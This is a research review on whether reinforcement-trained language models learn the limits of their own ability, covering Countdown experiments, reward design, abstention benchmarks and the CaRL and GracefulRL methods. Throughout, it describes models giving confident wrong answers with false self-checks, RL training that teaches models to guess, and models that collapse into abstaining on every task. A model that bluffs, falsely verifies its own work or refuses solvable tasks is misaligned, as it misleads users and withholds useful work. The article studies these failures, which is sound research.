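# Whether reinforcement-trained models learn the limits of their own ability and carry them over to harder tasks

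## What it means for a model to know the limits of its ability

Large language models produce an answer to almost any task, including tasks they have little chance of solving. Developers can train a model to abstain, or withhold an answer, by admitting failure, taking a safe fallback or handing the task to a person or a stronger system. To abstain at the right moments, a model must be able to judge, before or during an attempt, whether it will succeed (self-assessment). Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts, teaches this judgement and whether it carries over to harder or different tasks. Most of the direct evidence dates from 2025 and 2026 and comes from open models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial systems.

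A number puzzle called Countdown shows the problem on a small scale. The solver must combine a list of numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to reach a target, using each number exactly once. *Knowing When to Quit* (Guan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) includes one model's attempt to make 17 from 8, 12, 74, 88, 74, 67, 10 and 6. After several false starts, the model settled on (67 − (8 × 6 + 12 ÷ 6)) + (74 − 74) × (88 − 10). The expression does equal 17, but it uses the 6 twice. In its written check, the model recorded each number as used once and accepted the expression as correct.

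The puzzle has a solution close to the model's failed attempt: (67 − (8 × 6 + (12 − 10))) + (74 − 74) × 88. The best outcome would have been to find it. The second best would have been to admit failure, since a user can act on an admission but may not notice that an answer is wrong when it comes with a false check. It is harder to say whether the model should have kept searching or stopped, because that depends on how often this model solves puzzles of this kind.

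### Where the boundary lies

A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same model can solve a puzzle on one attempt and fail it on the next. Its success rate on a task is the probability that it solves the task in one attempt under stated conditions. The capability boundary separates tasks whose success rate is above a chosen threshold from tasks below it. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) call this boundary "operational" in *Stop Before You Fail*, by which they mean that it separates the questions a model eventually solves from those it does not, under one fixed evaluation setup.

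Whether a problem counts as within a model's ability depends on the length limit, the number of attempts and the rule for counting them. Guan and colleagues show another Countdown attempt that was still trying combinations when it reached a cap of 32,000 tokens (the word fragments models read and write), and the transcript can't show what a longer limit would have produced. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) sampled five answers to every question. They counted a mathematics problem as solvable if any of the five was right, but a multiple-choice science question only if at least three were.

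The two rules can classify the same task very differently. If a model's success rate is p, its chance of at least one correct answer in five independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^5, which reaches one half when p is about 0.13. Under the rule that requires at least three correct answers, that happens only when p is 0.5. A task with a success rate of 0.3 would count as solvable 83% of the time under the lenient rule and 16% of the time under the strict one.

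Yang and colleagues had a good reason to use the stricter rule for science questions. These questions offer about ten options, so a blind guess is right about one time in ten. Five blind guesses would include at least one correct answer 41% of the time, but three or more correct answers less than 1% of the time.

Some researchers use "boundary" in another sense. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) measures pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct, and uses pass@256 to approximate the limit of what a model can solve by reasoning. A problem with a success rate of only 0.003 has a better than even chance of counting as within that limit. Pass@256 doesn't measure whether a model can predict its own success. A model might solve many problems in 256 tries without being able to tell beforehand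 whether any one try will work, and a weak model could in principle identify its few successes perfectly.

### Missing facts, hard reasoning and impossible questions

A model may fail because it lacks a fact. It cannot reason its way to the population of a village that never appeared in its training data. Researchers call this limit a knowledge boundary, and Zhang and colleagues note that the common remedy is retrieval, which lets the model look things up. The puzzle Countdown supplies everything the solver needs, so the difficulty lies entirely in the search. Guan and colleagues chose Countdown and Sudoku for that reason. The cause of a failure is harder to identify in science exams, because a wrong answer in chemistry may come from a forgotten constant or a botched calculation, and a record of right and wrong answers does not distinguish the two.

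Questions with no answer are a separate case. Nobody can make 5 from 2 and 4 alone, so a model that replies "this is impossible" has answered correctly rather than abstained. Another of Guan and colleagues' puzzles, which asks for 151 from 99, 68, 52, 37, 65, 8, 90 and 44, does have a solution. A model they had trained to abstain tried several approaches, got no closer than 89, and wrote that it could not solve the problem, which was true. It would have been wrong to call the puzzle impossible, since (65 + 90) + (44 − 8 × (52 + 37)) ÷ (99 + 68) makes 151.

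### How the training methods work

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make a target output for a given task more likely. The targets may come from people, a stronger model or the model itself. To teach abstention, developers include abstentions among the targets. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT), developers collect outputs, discard those that fail a filter, and run SFT on the rest. Guan and colleagues kept correct solutions and valid abstentions. The collection stays fixed throughout training, even as the model changes.

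Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on its own attempts rather than on target outputs. A program checks each result and returns a reward, and training makes the better-rewarded attempts more likely. The model generates new attempts at every step, so they come from roughly its current version.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a common way of doing this. The model attempts the same task several times (16 in both Guan's and Yang's experiments). The algorithm calculates each attempt's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It then makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely in future and those with a negative advantage less likely, while limiting how far any single update can go.

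A model might make four attempts at one puzzle, with one correct answer, one abstention and two wrong answers. A right-or-wrong reward gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, so the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. A three-outcome reward ranks abstaining between a correct answer and a wrong one. Guan and colleagues used +1, 0 and −1, which gives an average of −0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.83.

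| Attempt | Right-or-wrong reward | Advantage | Three-outcome reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | +1.73 | +1 | +1.51 |
| Abstains | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | +0.30 |
| Wrong | 0 | −0.58 | −1 | −0.90 |
| Wrong | 0 | −0.58 | −1 | −0.90 |

For the same four attempts, the right-or-wrong reward makes both the errors and the abstention less likely, while the three-outcome reward makes the abstention more likely. If all four attempts had been wrong, every reward would have equalled the average, so every advantage would have been zero. Cai and colleagues point out that the hardest problems, which a model fails on every attempt, therefore contribute no reward signal.

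Yang and colleagues instead use GRPO to train a model to decide whether to solve a question itself or delegate it. During this training, the model reads the question, writes a short rationale and makes its decision without attempting the task. The reward is +1 if the decision matches a label that the researchers prepared from five earlier attempts by the model, and −1 otherwise. "Reinforcement learning for abstention" can thus mean training a model to give up partway through a problem or to predict, before starting, how well it would do.

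### Training moves the boundary

Both kinds of training change the weights the model uses to solve tasks, so a label that was accurate when training began can be out of date when it ends. Suppose a model solves some problem 10% of the time, fails all five labelling attempts, and learns to delegate it. If training meanwhile raises its success rate to 40%, that lesson is now wrong. Training can also make the model worse at a task, which is more worrying because the model then keeps attempting tasks it can no longer do.

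Yang and colleagues observed this second kind of drift in Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model they trained by SFT to output only labels for science questions. Over three passes through the data, its decisions increasingly agreed with the original labels. But its accuracy at answering the questions collapsed after the first pass, and its decisions agreed less and less with labels based on its current performance. Someone checking only the original labels would have seen steady progress, so the researchers retest each trained model and judge its decisions against its current ability.

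How far the boundary moves depends on the training. When Yang and colleagues rewarded only the decision to solve or delegate, an average of 4.5% of the solvability labels changed across eight mathematics and coding settings. They expected 5.4% to change from sampling noise alone, so they found no measurable shift in the boundary. Cai and colleagues tried to move the boundary by combining a few worked examples from a stronger model with reinforcement learning on problems near the limit of what a model could solve. This raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the untrained models. Any self-assessment learned before such training would need to be checked again afterwards.

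### When a model should answer

Even a model that knew its success rate on every task would need a rule for when to answer. C. K. Chow gave one in 1970 for pattern-recognition systems, and *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) restates it. Suppose the penalty is 0 for a correct answer, 1 for a wrong answer and c for abstaining. If an answer has probability p of being right, the average penalty for giving it is 1 − p, so the system should answer only when p is greater than 1 − c. With a penalty of 0.2 for abstaining, it should answer only when p is above 0.8.

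The success rate below which a model should abstain therefore depends partly on how bad a wrong answer is compared with abstaining, which no study of the model alone can settle. A wrong diagnosis does serious harm and justifies a high threshold, while a wrong guess in a puzzle game does almost none. The labelling rules described earlier imply such comparisons too. A threshold of 0.13 suits someone for whom abstaining is 87% as bad as being wrong, and a threshold of 0.5 suits someone for whom it is half as bad. Yang and colleagues state that their mathematics label records success within five attempts, not reliable success on one, so a user who sees only a single answer may want a stricter threshold. The rewards used in training also imply thresholds.

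A model can also abstain well under Chow's rule without accurately estimating its chance of being right, because it only has to judge whether that chance is above the threshold. Charoenphakdee and colleagues point out that a system with a threshold of 0.8 will answer at both 0.88 and 0.96, so confusing the two doesn't change its decision.

### Scoring the choice

Yang and colleagues explain their main measure with an invented test of 100 tasks, 60 of which the model can solve:

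| | Model attempts | Model abstains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solvable | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Not solvable | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The 20 attempts at tasks the model can't solve show overconfidence, and the 10 needless abstentions show excessive caution. Guan and colleagues use the futile rate, which is the share of unsolved tasks on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. If the model solves every solvable task it attempts, 50 tasks remain unsolved, 20 because of wrong answers and 30 because of abstentions, so its futile rate is 40%. A model that always abstained would have the best possible futile rate, zero, so the rate should be reported with accuracy.

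Macro F1 reflects both kinds of mistake. It is the unweighted average of two F1 scores, one for attempting and one for abstaining. Each F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision (how often the decision was right when the model made it) and recall (how often the model made the decision when the task called for it). For attempting, precision is 50/70 and recall is 50/60, so F1 is 0.77. For abstaining, precision is 20/30 and recall is 20/40, so F1 is 0.57. Macro F1 is therefore 0.67. A model that attempted all 100 tasks would score 0.75 on attempting and 0 on abstaining, for a macro F1 of 0.375.

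The choice of protocol determines which boundary the model has to learn, but in Yang and colleagues' reinforcement learning on mathematics, it made little difference to how well the model learned it. Macro F1 was between 0.78 and 0.82 when they varied the number of labelling attempts, and 0.83 when they required three correct answers out of five.

People often confuse two properties of stated confidence, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Discrimination is how well the model tells solvable tasks from unsolvable ones, whatever its average confidence. A model that reported 60% confidence on each of the 100 tasks above would be perfectly calibrated overall, but its confidence would not help anyone decide which tasks to attempt. A model that reported 95% on every solvable task and 90% on every unsolvable one would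 be badly calibrated, but a cut-off at 92% would sort all the tasks correctly.

When a model simply decides whether to attempt or abstain, it can also attempt about the right share of problems without reliably identifying which ones it can solve. One version of Qwen3-4B, which Yang and colleagues had fine-tuned on a stronger model's rationales, chose to attempt 82.4% of the mathematics problems and could solve 81.8%. Only 79.0% of its individual decisions were right, compared with about 71% for a model attempting problems at random at the same rate.

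### From predicting knowledge to predicting success

The idea of training a model to predict whether it knows an answer goes back to Kadavath and colleagues' *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). According to Yang and colleagues, that paper distinguished P(True), the probability that an answer the model has already produced is correct, from P(IK), for "I know", the probability that the model knows the answer to a question. Kadavath and colleagues trained a predictor of P(IK) and tested it across different tasks. They found that larger models could give useful signals about their own correctness when the question was in the right format.

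Later work extended the idea in several directions, which Yang and colleagues also survey. Yin and colleagues (2023) tested whether models recognise unanswerable questions. In 2024, Hanning Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models to reply "I don't know", and Kapoor and colleagues argued that prompting alone gives poor estimates of uncertainty and that fine-tuning improves them considerably. Damani and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models for correct answers and calibrated confidence together. Barkan and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict their own success at tasks and found that every model they tested was overconfident.

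Yang and colleagues found a similar result when they tested self-assessment in models that had not been trained for it. They gave 490 mathematics problems to models from six families, including commercial models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1, and asked each model to choose between solving and delegating each problem before starting it. Every model chose to solve more problems than it got right in a separate single attempt, and some chose to solve nearly all 490. The researchers tried only one style of prompt, so a better one might narrow the gap.

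## The case that reinforcement learning teaches models to guess

Some researchers attribute this overconfidence to scoring. When only correct answers earn credit, a wrong answer scores no lower than an admission of ignorance, so a guess that might be right has a higher expected score than abstaining. On this view, reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers trains models not to abstain, even on tasks they will almost certainly fail.

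The argument is a special case of Chow's rule. Suppose a correct answer earns the reward R_c, a wrong one R_w and an abstention R_a. A model with probability p of being right earns pR_c + (1 − p)R_w on average by answering. This exceeds R_a when p is greater than (R_a − R_w)/(R_c − R_w). A right-or-wrong reward gives errors and abstentions the same amount, so the threshold is zero and the model should answer whenever it has any chance of being right.

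Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most tests reward guessing. They compare language models to students who bluff in exams because a blank earns nothing. In one example, they asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. A random date has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so on most tests a guess scores higher on average than "I don't know", which earns zero. The researchers checked ten benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but may still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains false statements.

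Test scores don't change a model's weights, so the argument needs another step to apply to reinforcement learning. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out that developers use test scores to choose their data, model designs and training algorithms, which favours models that guess. The link is more direct when training rewards answers in the same way that tests score them. Vempala (2025), one of Kalai's co-authors, argued in a talk called *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the later stages of training penalise "I don't know" as heavily as a wrong answer.

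Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, applies the argument to GRPO. Developers use GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, for both testing and training. A model trained on it earns nothing for any response that lacks the right number. Ravikumar concludes that the model learns to always answer, and that this habit spreads to tasks where it should decline. He also cites Bastounis and colleagues (2024), who proved that any system that always answers and reasons consistently across rewordings of a problem must be wrong infinitely often on some classes of problem. He doesn't claim that current language models reason this consistently, so his case against right-or-wrong rewards rests on the experiments he cites, not the theorem.

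Reinforcement learning on human ratings may also encourage guessing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so a plausible made-up answer can score higher than an admission of ignorance. But Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which training on human preferences reduced false statements, so ratings don't always encourage guessing.

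Under GRPO, the argument is weaker for tasks far beyond the model's ability. The model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all get the same reward, so a right-or-wrong reward discourages abstaining only when at least one attempt in the group is correct. If a model solves a puzzle once in 100 attempts, a group of 16 has about a 15% chance of including a correct one. Training therefore discourages abstaining mostly on tasks the model can sometimes solve, and the model stops abstaining on hopeless tasks only if the habit of guessing carries over to them.

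### Guessing on Countdown

Guan and colleagues measured how often five open models (Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, Qwen3-235B-A22B, gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-V3.2) abstained on Countdown puzzles with three to eight numbers. They tested each model with an ordinary prompt and with one that encouraged it to report when a puzzle was beyond its ability. With the ordinary prompt, only DeepSeek-V3.2's responses contained any sign of self-doubt, in fewer than 1% of cases. The second prompt led DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-235B-A22B to abstain more often, but gpt-oss-120b still never did. Even with the second prompt, more than 80% of the futile attempts on the hardest puzzles remained.

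Most of the failures, between 57% and 68% depending on the difficulty, were plausible solutions with a hidden mistake, like the attempt at 17 that used the 6 twice. Another 30% to 40% were searches that never ended. Simple repetition fell from 13% to 2% of failures as the puzzles got harder, so the hardest puzzles produced more of the errors that a user is likely to miss.

The researchers then sampled several responses from Qwen3-32B to each puzzle and counted a puzzle as solvable if more than half were correct. The model answered a puzzle it could not reliably solve in 20% of all cases, and abstained on one it could solve in only 3.4%. These are shares of all the puzzles, so a different mix of easy and hard ones would change both figures.

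As the puzzles got harder, the share of unsolvable ones on which Qwen3-32B abstained fell from 100% at the easiest level to about 30% at the hardest, while the share of solvable ones on which it abstained needlessly rose from zero to 10%. A general bias towards guessing would explain the first change but not the second. The model also seems to have been worse at telling which puzzles it could solve when they were hard.

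Guan and colleagues tested only the finished versions of the five models, so these results can't show that reinforcement learning caused the guessing. Their training experiment is better evidence. They trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B with GRPO on 3,000 puzzles with four, six or eight numbers. The reward was +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, which produces the same advantages as rewards of 1 and 0. They then tested both models on 300 new puzzles, with eight responses to each.

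| Model | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Futile rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 59.7% | 13.9% | 26.4% | 65.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, after training | 64.1% | 0.3% | 35.6% | 99.0% |
| Qwen3-14B, before training | 63.3% | 7.9% | 28.9% | 78.6% |
| Qwen3-14B, after training | 56.4% | 2.2% | 41.4% | 95.0% |

The 8B model's abstentions fell from about 334 of its 2,400 responses to 8. Correct answers rose by 4.4 percentage points and wrong ones by 9.2, so on net about a third of the answers that replaced abstentions were right. This makes the model more useful to someone who would accept an answer with a one in three chance of being right, but less useful to anyone stricter.

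After training, the 14B model abstained less often and solved fewer puzzles. Training that rewards accuracy shouldn't lower it, even if it teaches the model to guess, so something else must have gone wrong in that run. The 8B result is clearer evidence for the guessing argument, though it comes from one small model and one kind of puzzle.

The table also conflicts with Guan and colleagues' statement elsewhere in the paper that models without further training never abstain on Countdown. In the table, these models abstain 13.9% and 7.9% of the time. The training experiment probably used a prompt that invites abstention, although the paper doesn't specify the prompt. If so, reinforcement learning taught the 8B model to ignore an explicit invitation to admit failure.

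Training on Countdown had little effect on how often the models abstained on Sudoku. The 8B model's abstention rate rose from 10.6% to 13.1%, and the 14B model's fell from 18.6% to 13.1%. The 8B model's futile rate fell from 89.4% to 85.0%, and the 14B model's rose from 80.5% to 83.0%. These results don't clearly support Ravikumar's claim that the habit of answering spreads to other tasks, though both models were answering wrongly on most of the Sudokus they failed even before the training.

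### Questions that nobody can answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) looks for the same effect on questions that lack a definite answer. It combines 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 such questions. One asks how much prednisone to give a dog that needs 5 mg per kilogram, but leaves out the dog's weight. Others rest on a false premise, depend on personal opinion or ask about things nobody knows. The researchers also made mathematics and science problems unanswerable by deleting the information before the final question. A language model judged whether each response was an abstention, and it was right on 88% of a sample that people checked.

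Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, with the instruction-tuned models they were built from. On questions where a model should abstain, the reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. The drop extended to mathematics and science, the main subjects of reasoning training. Letting one of the reasoning models, s1.1, reason at greater length made its answers more accurate, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse.

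Ravikumar cites the 24% figure to argue against right-or-wrong rewards, but it is only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning. Both reasoning models, s1.1 and DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B, learned to reason by supervised fine-tuning on other models' written reasoning. They may have copied habits that those other models learned through reinforcement learning, but they were not themselves rewarded for guessing.

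Tülu 3, a family of open models, allows a more direct comparison because its developers released a copy after each stage of training. Kirichenko and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning and then training on human preferences generally improved abstention. The last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on mathematics and instruction-following, made it worse. They suspect that a clear-cut reward for correctness affects how a model handles uncertain questions. On questions with missing context, however, abstention had already fallen sharply during supervised fine-tuning. They suggest that the fine-tuning data contained too few such questions.

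Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, compared the reasoning and instruction-tuned versions of models from six families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They used 500 questions from AbstentionBench and 500 from QuestBench, which removes one necessary quantity from school mathematics problems, and warned every model that information might be missing. The instruction-tuned models were better at abstaining on unanswerable questions than at answering the others, while the reasoning models were better at answering. Tsvilodub and colleagues attribute the difference to reasoning training. Part of it may arise because the reasoning models give better answers, which would widen the gap between answering and abstaining even if they were no worse at abstaining.

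Both groups found signs that the models had detected the problem. Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning models often expressed uncertainty in their working but still gave a definite answer. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that the first quarter of the working was usually enough to identify the missing information, but the models kept reasoning past that point. Training may therefore have made the models less likely to abstain without removing their ability to detect that a question is missing something.

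However, noticing that a question lacks information is a different skill from recognising one's own limits. No model can calculate the dog's dose without its weight, and a careful reader can spot the omission without knowing anything about the model. A Countdown puzzle with eight numbers has a solution, and whether a model should attempt it depends on that model's success rate. Training on mathematics problems could also reduce abstention simply because nearly all such problems have an answer, so a model may learn to expect one and invent whatever is missing. That habit need not affect how well the model judges its chances on a hard problem that is properly stated. AbstentionBench covers far more models and questions than the Countdown experiment, but it is weaker evidence about tasks beyond a model's ability.

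### Overconfidence in commercial models

In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. In some runs they told the models how each response would be scored. One version gave 75% of full credit for abstaining, which makes answering worthwhile only when a model is more than 75% likely to be right. All four models abstained more as the credit for abstaining rose, but not enough. When abstaining earned 75% or 90% of full credit, each model would have scored higher by abstaining on every question, so in the 75% case fewer than three in four of the answers it gave were correct. When abstaining earned 50%, all four scored higher than they would have by always abstaining.

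The same study shows how scoring can discourage a remedy for guessing. The researchers had each model answer a question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. Without any instructions about scoring, this cut GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44% of questions to 14%. Its correct answers also fell, from 49% to 42%, so a leaderboard that counts only correct answers would rank the more cautious version lower. Companies still sometimes release cautious models. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors on SimpleQA than the older o4-mini because it abstains more, though it also answers slightly fewer questions correctly.

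These four models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. SimpleQA also tests factual knowledge, so it doesn't measure how well a model judges its chances on a long reasoning problem. Still, the results are consistent with the overconfidence that Barkan et al. and Yang et al. found. All of these studies tested finished models, so none can settle whether reinforcement learning or another stage of training caused the overconfidence.

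### Whether the reward is to blame

Defenders of reinforcement learning reply that the reward is at fault. The guessing argument supports them, since changing the reward changes the threshold for answering. Kalai and colleagues propose that tests should state a confidence threshold t, give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for abstaining, and deduct t/(1 − t) points for an error. The deduction is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. A developer could use the same numbers as rewards in training. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* also rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, because models can abstain when they are uncertain.

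This reply accounts well for the 8B model's behaviour on Countdown, where the reward treated abstentions and errors alike, and for the drop in abstention during the last stage of Tülu 3's training. Tsvilodub and colleagues provide direct support for it. They used GRPO to train four reasoning models on questions, about 60% of them unanswerable, and rewarded the models for abstaining on the unanswerable ones. Even the simplest version of this reward made all four models abstain more often on those questions, while accuracy on the answerable ones fell by only about two percentage points. The same algorithm can thus increase abstention, at least on questions that no model could answer.

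The reply is weaker when abstention disappears without a right-or-wrong reward. It can explain the losses during supervised fine-tuning only indirectly, if at all. Ravikumar also describes experiments by Yin and colleagues (2026), who gave models requests that called for a tool when the right tool was unavailable. Reinforcement learning on GSM8K, which involves no tools, made the models more likely to call tools they didn't have. A right-or-wrong reward could explain that result. But the models also did this more when the researchers switched on reasoning through the prompt, which involves no training.

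A better reward is not always enough either. When Guan and colleagues ranked abstaining above errors, their 8B model still had a futile rate of 99%, although the same change worked much better for the 14B model. The commercial models on SimpleQA still answered too often even though they were given the exact value of abstaining. A threshold helps only if the model can judge which side of it a question falls on, so a reward for abstaining would have to teach that judgement as well as a willingness to abstain.

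## The case that rewarding abstention teaches a model its limits

Supporters of reinforcement learning argue that a suitable reward can teach a model both to judge when it is likely to fail and to be willing to abstain when it is. If abstaining earns less than a correct answer but more than a wrong one, a model earns the most by abstaining on tasks it would probably fail. Nobody has to label those tasks in advance, because the model's own successes and failures identify them. Because the model keeps making new attempts, it can also learn to change which tasks it abstains on as its ability changes.

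### From rewards to thresholds

*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a model a reward of 1 for a correct answer, c for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer, with c between 0 and 1. By the formula given earlier, answering has a higher average reward than abstaining when the model's success rate is above c. If c is 0.4, a model that solves a task 30% of the time should abstain, because answering would average only 0.3, while a model that solves it 50% of the time should answer.

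Other researchers give 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −L for a wrong answer. The same formula puts the threshold for answering at L/(1 + L), or 3/4 when L is 3. With that penalty, a model that solves a task 70% of the time would average 0.7 − 3 × 0.3 = −0.2 by answering, so it should abstain. Guan and colleagues used a penalty of 1 on Countdown, which sets the threshold at 1/2.

These rewards give a model an incentive to distinguish the tasks it can usually solve from those it usually can't. Suppose a model solves half its training tasks 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, and that abstaining earns 0.6. If the model can't tell the two halves apart, it expects to solve any given task 50% of the time, so its best strategy is to always abstain and earn 0.6. If it can tell them apart, it answers the easy half, abstains on the rest and averages 0.75. The extra 0.15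 is the incentive to learn self-assessment. That incentive disappears if the model's success rates on the training tasks are all above 60% or all below it.

Rewarding abstention doesn't guarantee that a model will learn when to abstain. Models trained this way have sometimes stopped abstaining altogether and sometimes abstained on every question.

### When the model stops abstaining

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model already shows, so a model that never abstains is never rewarded for it. Guan and colleagues say this is why the three-outcome reward failed on Qwen3-8B. They tried rewards of 0 and 0.5 for abstaining, with 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Raising the abstention reward from 0 to 0.5 raises the threshold for answering from 0.5 to 0.75. In both cases the trained model abstained in fewer than 1% of its responses, and its futile rate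 was 99% with a reward of 0 and 98% with 0.5. Qwen3-14B did much better, and its futile rate fell from 79% to 23% with a reward of 0 for abstaining.

Rarity alone can't explain why a model stops abstaining. In the same results, the 8B model abstained in 13.9% of its responses before training and the 14B model in 7.9%. If training began at similar rates, a group of 16 attempts would have contained about two abstentions from the smaller model and one from the larger, yet it was the smaller model that stopped abstaining.

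The threshold may have played a part. With a penalty of 1, GRPO makes an abstention more likely only when wrong answers outnumber correct ones in the group. The 8B model solved about 60% of the puzzles, so training would have discouraged abstaining in many groups, and the model could have carried this over to the hard puzzles. Raising the value of abstaining to 0.5 should have weakened this effect, but it made almost no difference. A comparison of two models also doesn't show that size was the cause.

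### Rewriting failures as abstentions

Guan and colleagues' remedy, capability-aligned reinforcement learning (CaRL), adds abstentions to the training data. At each step the model makes 16 attempts at a puzzle, and a program scores each one +1, 0 or −1. The algorithm then copies every wrong attempt, keeping the reasoning but replacing the final answer with an apology that the model can't solve the problem. The model adds a short summary of how far it got. The copy earns 0, the reward for abstaining, and joins the original in the group, where the original keeps its −1. GRPO then calculates advantages over the enlarged group.

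The effect depends on how often the model solved the puzzle. The table shows the advantages for three groups of 16 attempts, assuming the model never abstained unprompted.

| Original attempts | Correct | Rewritten as abstention | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 correct, 4 wrong | +0.75 | −0.50 | −1.75 |
| 4 correct, 12 wrong | +1.84 | +0.41 | −1.02 |
| 16 wrong | none | +1.00 | −1.00 |

Training makes the added abstentions less likely on puzzles the model usually solves, so CaRL doesn't push the model to abstain everywhere. CaRL also lets the model learn from puzzles it always fails, because the rewritten attempts earn a different reward from the originals.

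| Model | Training | Correct | Abstained | Futile rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Three-outcome reward alone | 62.7% | 0.5% | 99% |
| Qwen3-8B | CaRL | 61.0% | 37.2% | 7% |
| Qwen3-14B | Three-outcome reward alone | 68.2% | 24.6% | 23% |
| Qwen3-14B | CaRL | 67.3% | 32.5% | 1% |

CaRL nearly eliminated wrong answers on new Countdown puzzles, and it lowered each model's accuracy by less than two percentage points compared with using the reward alone. The 8B model's futile rate may be lower than reported, since its shares of correct answers and abstentions imply about 5%. The method combines reinforcement learning with some imitation, because the researchers supplied part of the text in each rewritten attempt.

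Countdown is also an unusually favourable task for abstention, because it is easy to check whether an expression reaches the target and uses each number once. A model that searches, checks each attempt and abstains when nothing works will make almost no errors, even if it could not predict whether it would succeed. CaRL may have taught the models to check their work and report the result. That skill is useful, but it is narrower than estimating a success rate and would help less on problems where wrong answers are hard to detect.

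### When the model always abstains

The opposite failure is that a model abstains so often that it stops improving. If a model solves 20% of its tasks and abstaining earns 0.4, abstaining is the better choice at its current ability. But developers also want training to raise that 20%, and a model can't get better at tasks it no longer attempts.

Once a model abstains almost every time, ordinary reinforcement learning has trouble teaching it to answer again. The gradient of the expected reward sets the direction and size of each change to the model's weights. Arora and colleagues proved that as the probability of one outcome approaches 1, this gradient shrinks towards zero at least as fast as the total probability of the other outcomes.

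A simplified model with one adjustable number for each outcome shows why. The push towards success equals the probability of success times the gap between the reward for success and the average reward. If success earns 1, abstaining earns 0.4, and the model abstains in nearly every attempt but succeeds in one out of a thousand, the push is about 0.001 × 0.6, or 0.0006. About 98% of groups of 16 attempts would contain no success.

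Arora and colleagues demonstrated the problem in SafeMaze, a navigation task on a 15 × 15 grid. An agent can try to reach a goal within 50 steps, or abstain by taking a clear passage to a nearby safe square. Hitting a wall or running out of steps is an error. Every maze has a solution. The agent is a neural network with 4 million parameters, not a language model, and had practiced reaching both destinations somewhat before the experiment. The researchers trained it with RLOO, a relative of GRPO that compares each attempt with the average of the others in its group.

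| Reward for the safe square (c) | Result of training |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | The agent stopped using the safe square and made many errors |
| 0.2 | It still reached the goal sometimes, but soon stopped improving and mostly chose the safe square |
| 0.3 and above | It quickly came to choose the safe square every time |

The agent's success rate at the start was close to 0.2, so the table fits the account above. The agent stopped abstaining when abstaining was worth much less than an average attempt, and gave up on the goal when abstaining was worth more. GRPO collapsed in the same way at 0.4, the only value tested. The researchers also tried rewarding the agent for varying its actions, a standard way to encourage exploration, but no strength of this bonus preserved success.

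The collapse also occurred in a language model. Arora and colleagues set c to 0.4 and used RLOO to train Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small model that had not been trained to follow instructions, on mathematics problems. The model ended up abstaining on every problem.

In mathematics, Arora and colleagues tied the reward for abstaining to the model's current success rate, so that attempting was always worthwhile on average. Abstention disappeared. A 1.7B model was abstaining in fewer than 0.5% of attempts after about 260 training steps. A 4B model first learned to abstain about 30% of the time, then abruptly stopped at around step 850. By the end of training, about 57% of its attempts were wrong.

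### An objective that resists collapse

Arora and colleagues' own method, GracefulRL, changes what training maximises. Instead of the expected reward, it maximises

(1 − c) log P(success) + c log(1 − P(error)).

The logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero, so the first term becomes very negative if the model stops succeeding, and both terms do if it makes only errors. Only success matters when c is 0, and only avoiding errors matters when c is 1, which makes abstaining as good as succeeding in that case. In the simplified model above, the push towards success is now about 0.6 instead of 0.0006, because the logarithm cancels the tiny probability of success.

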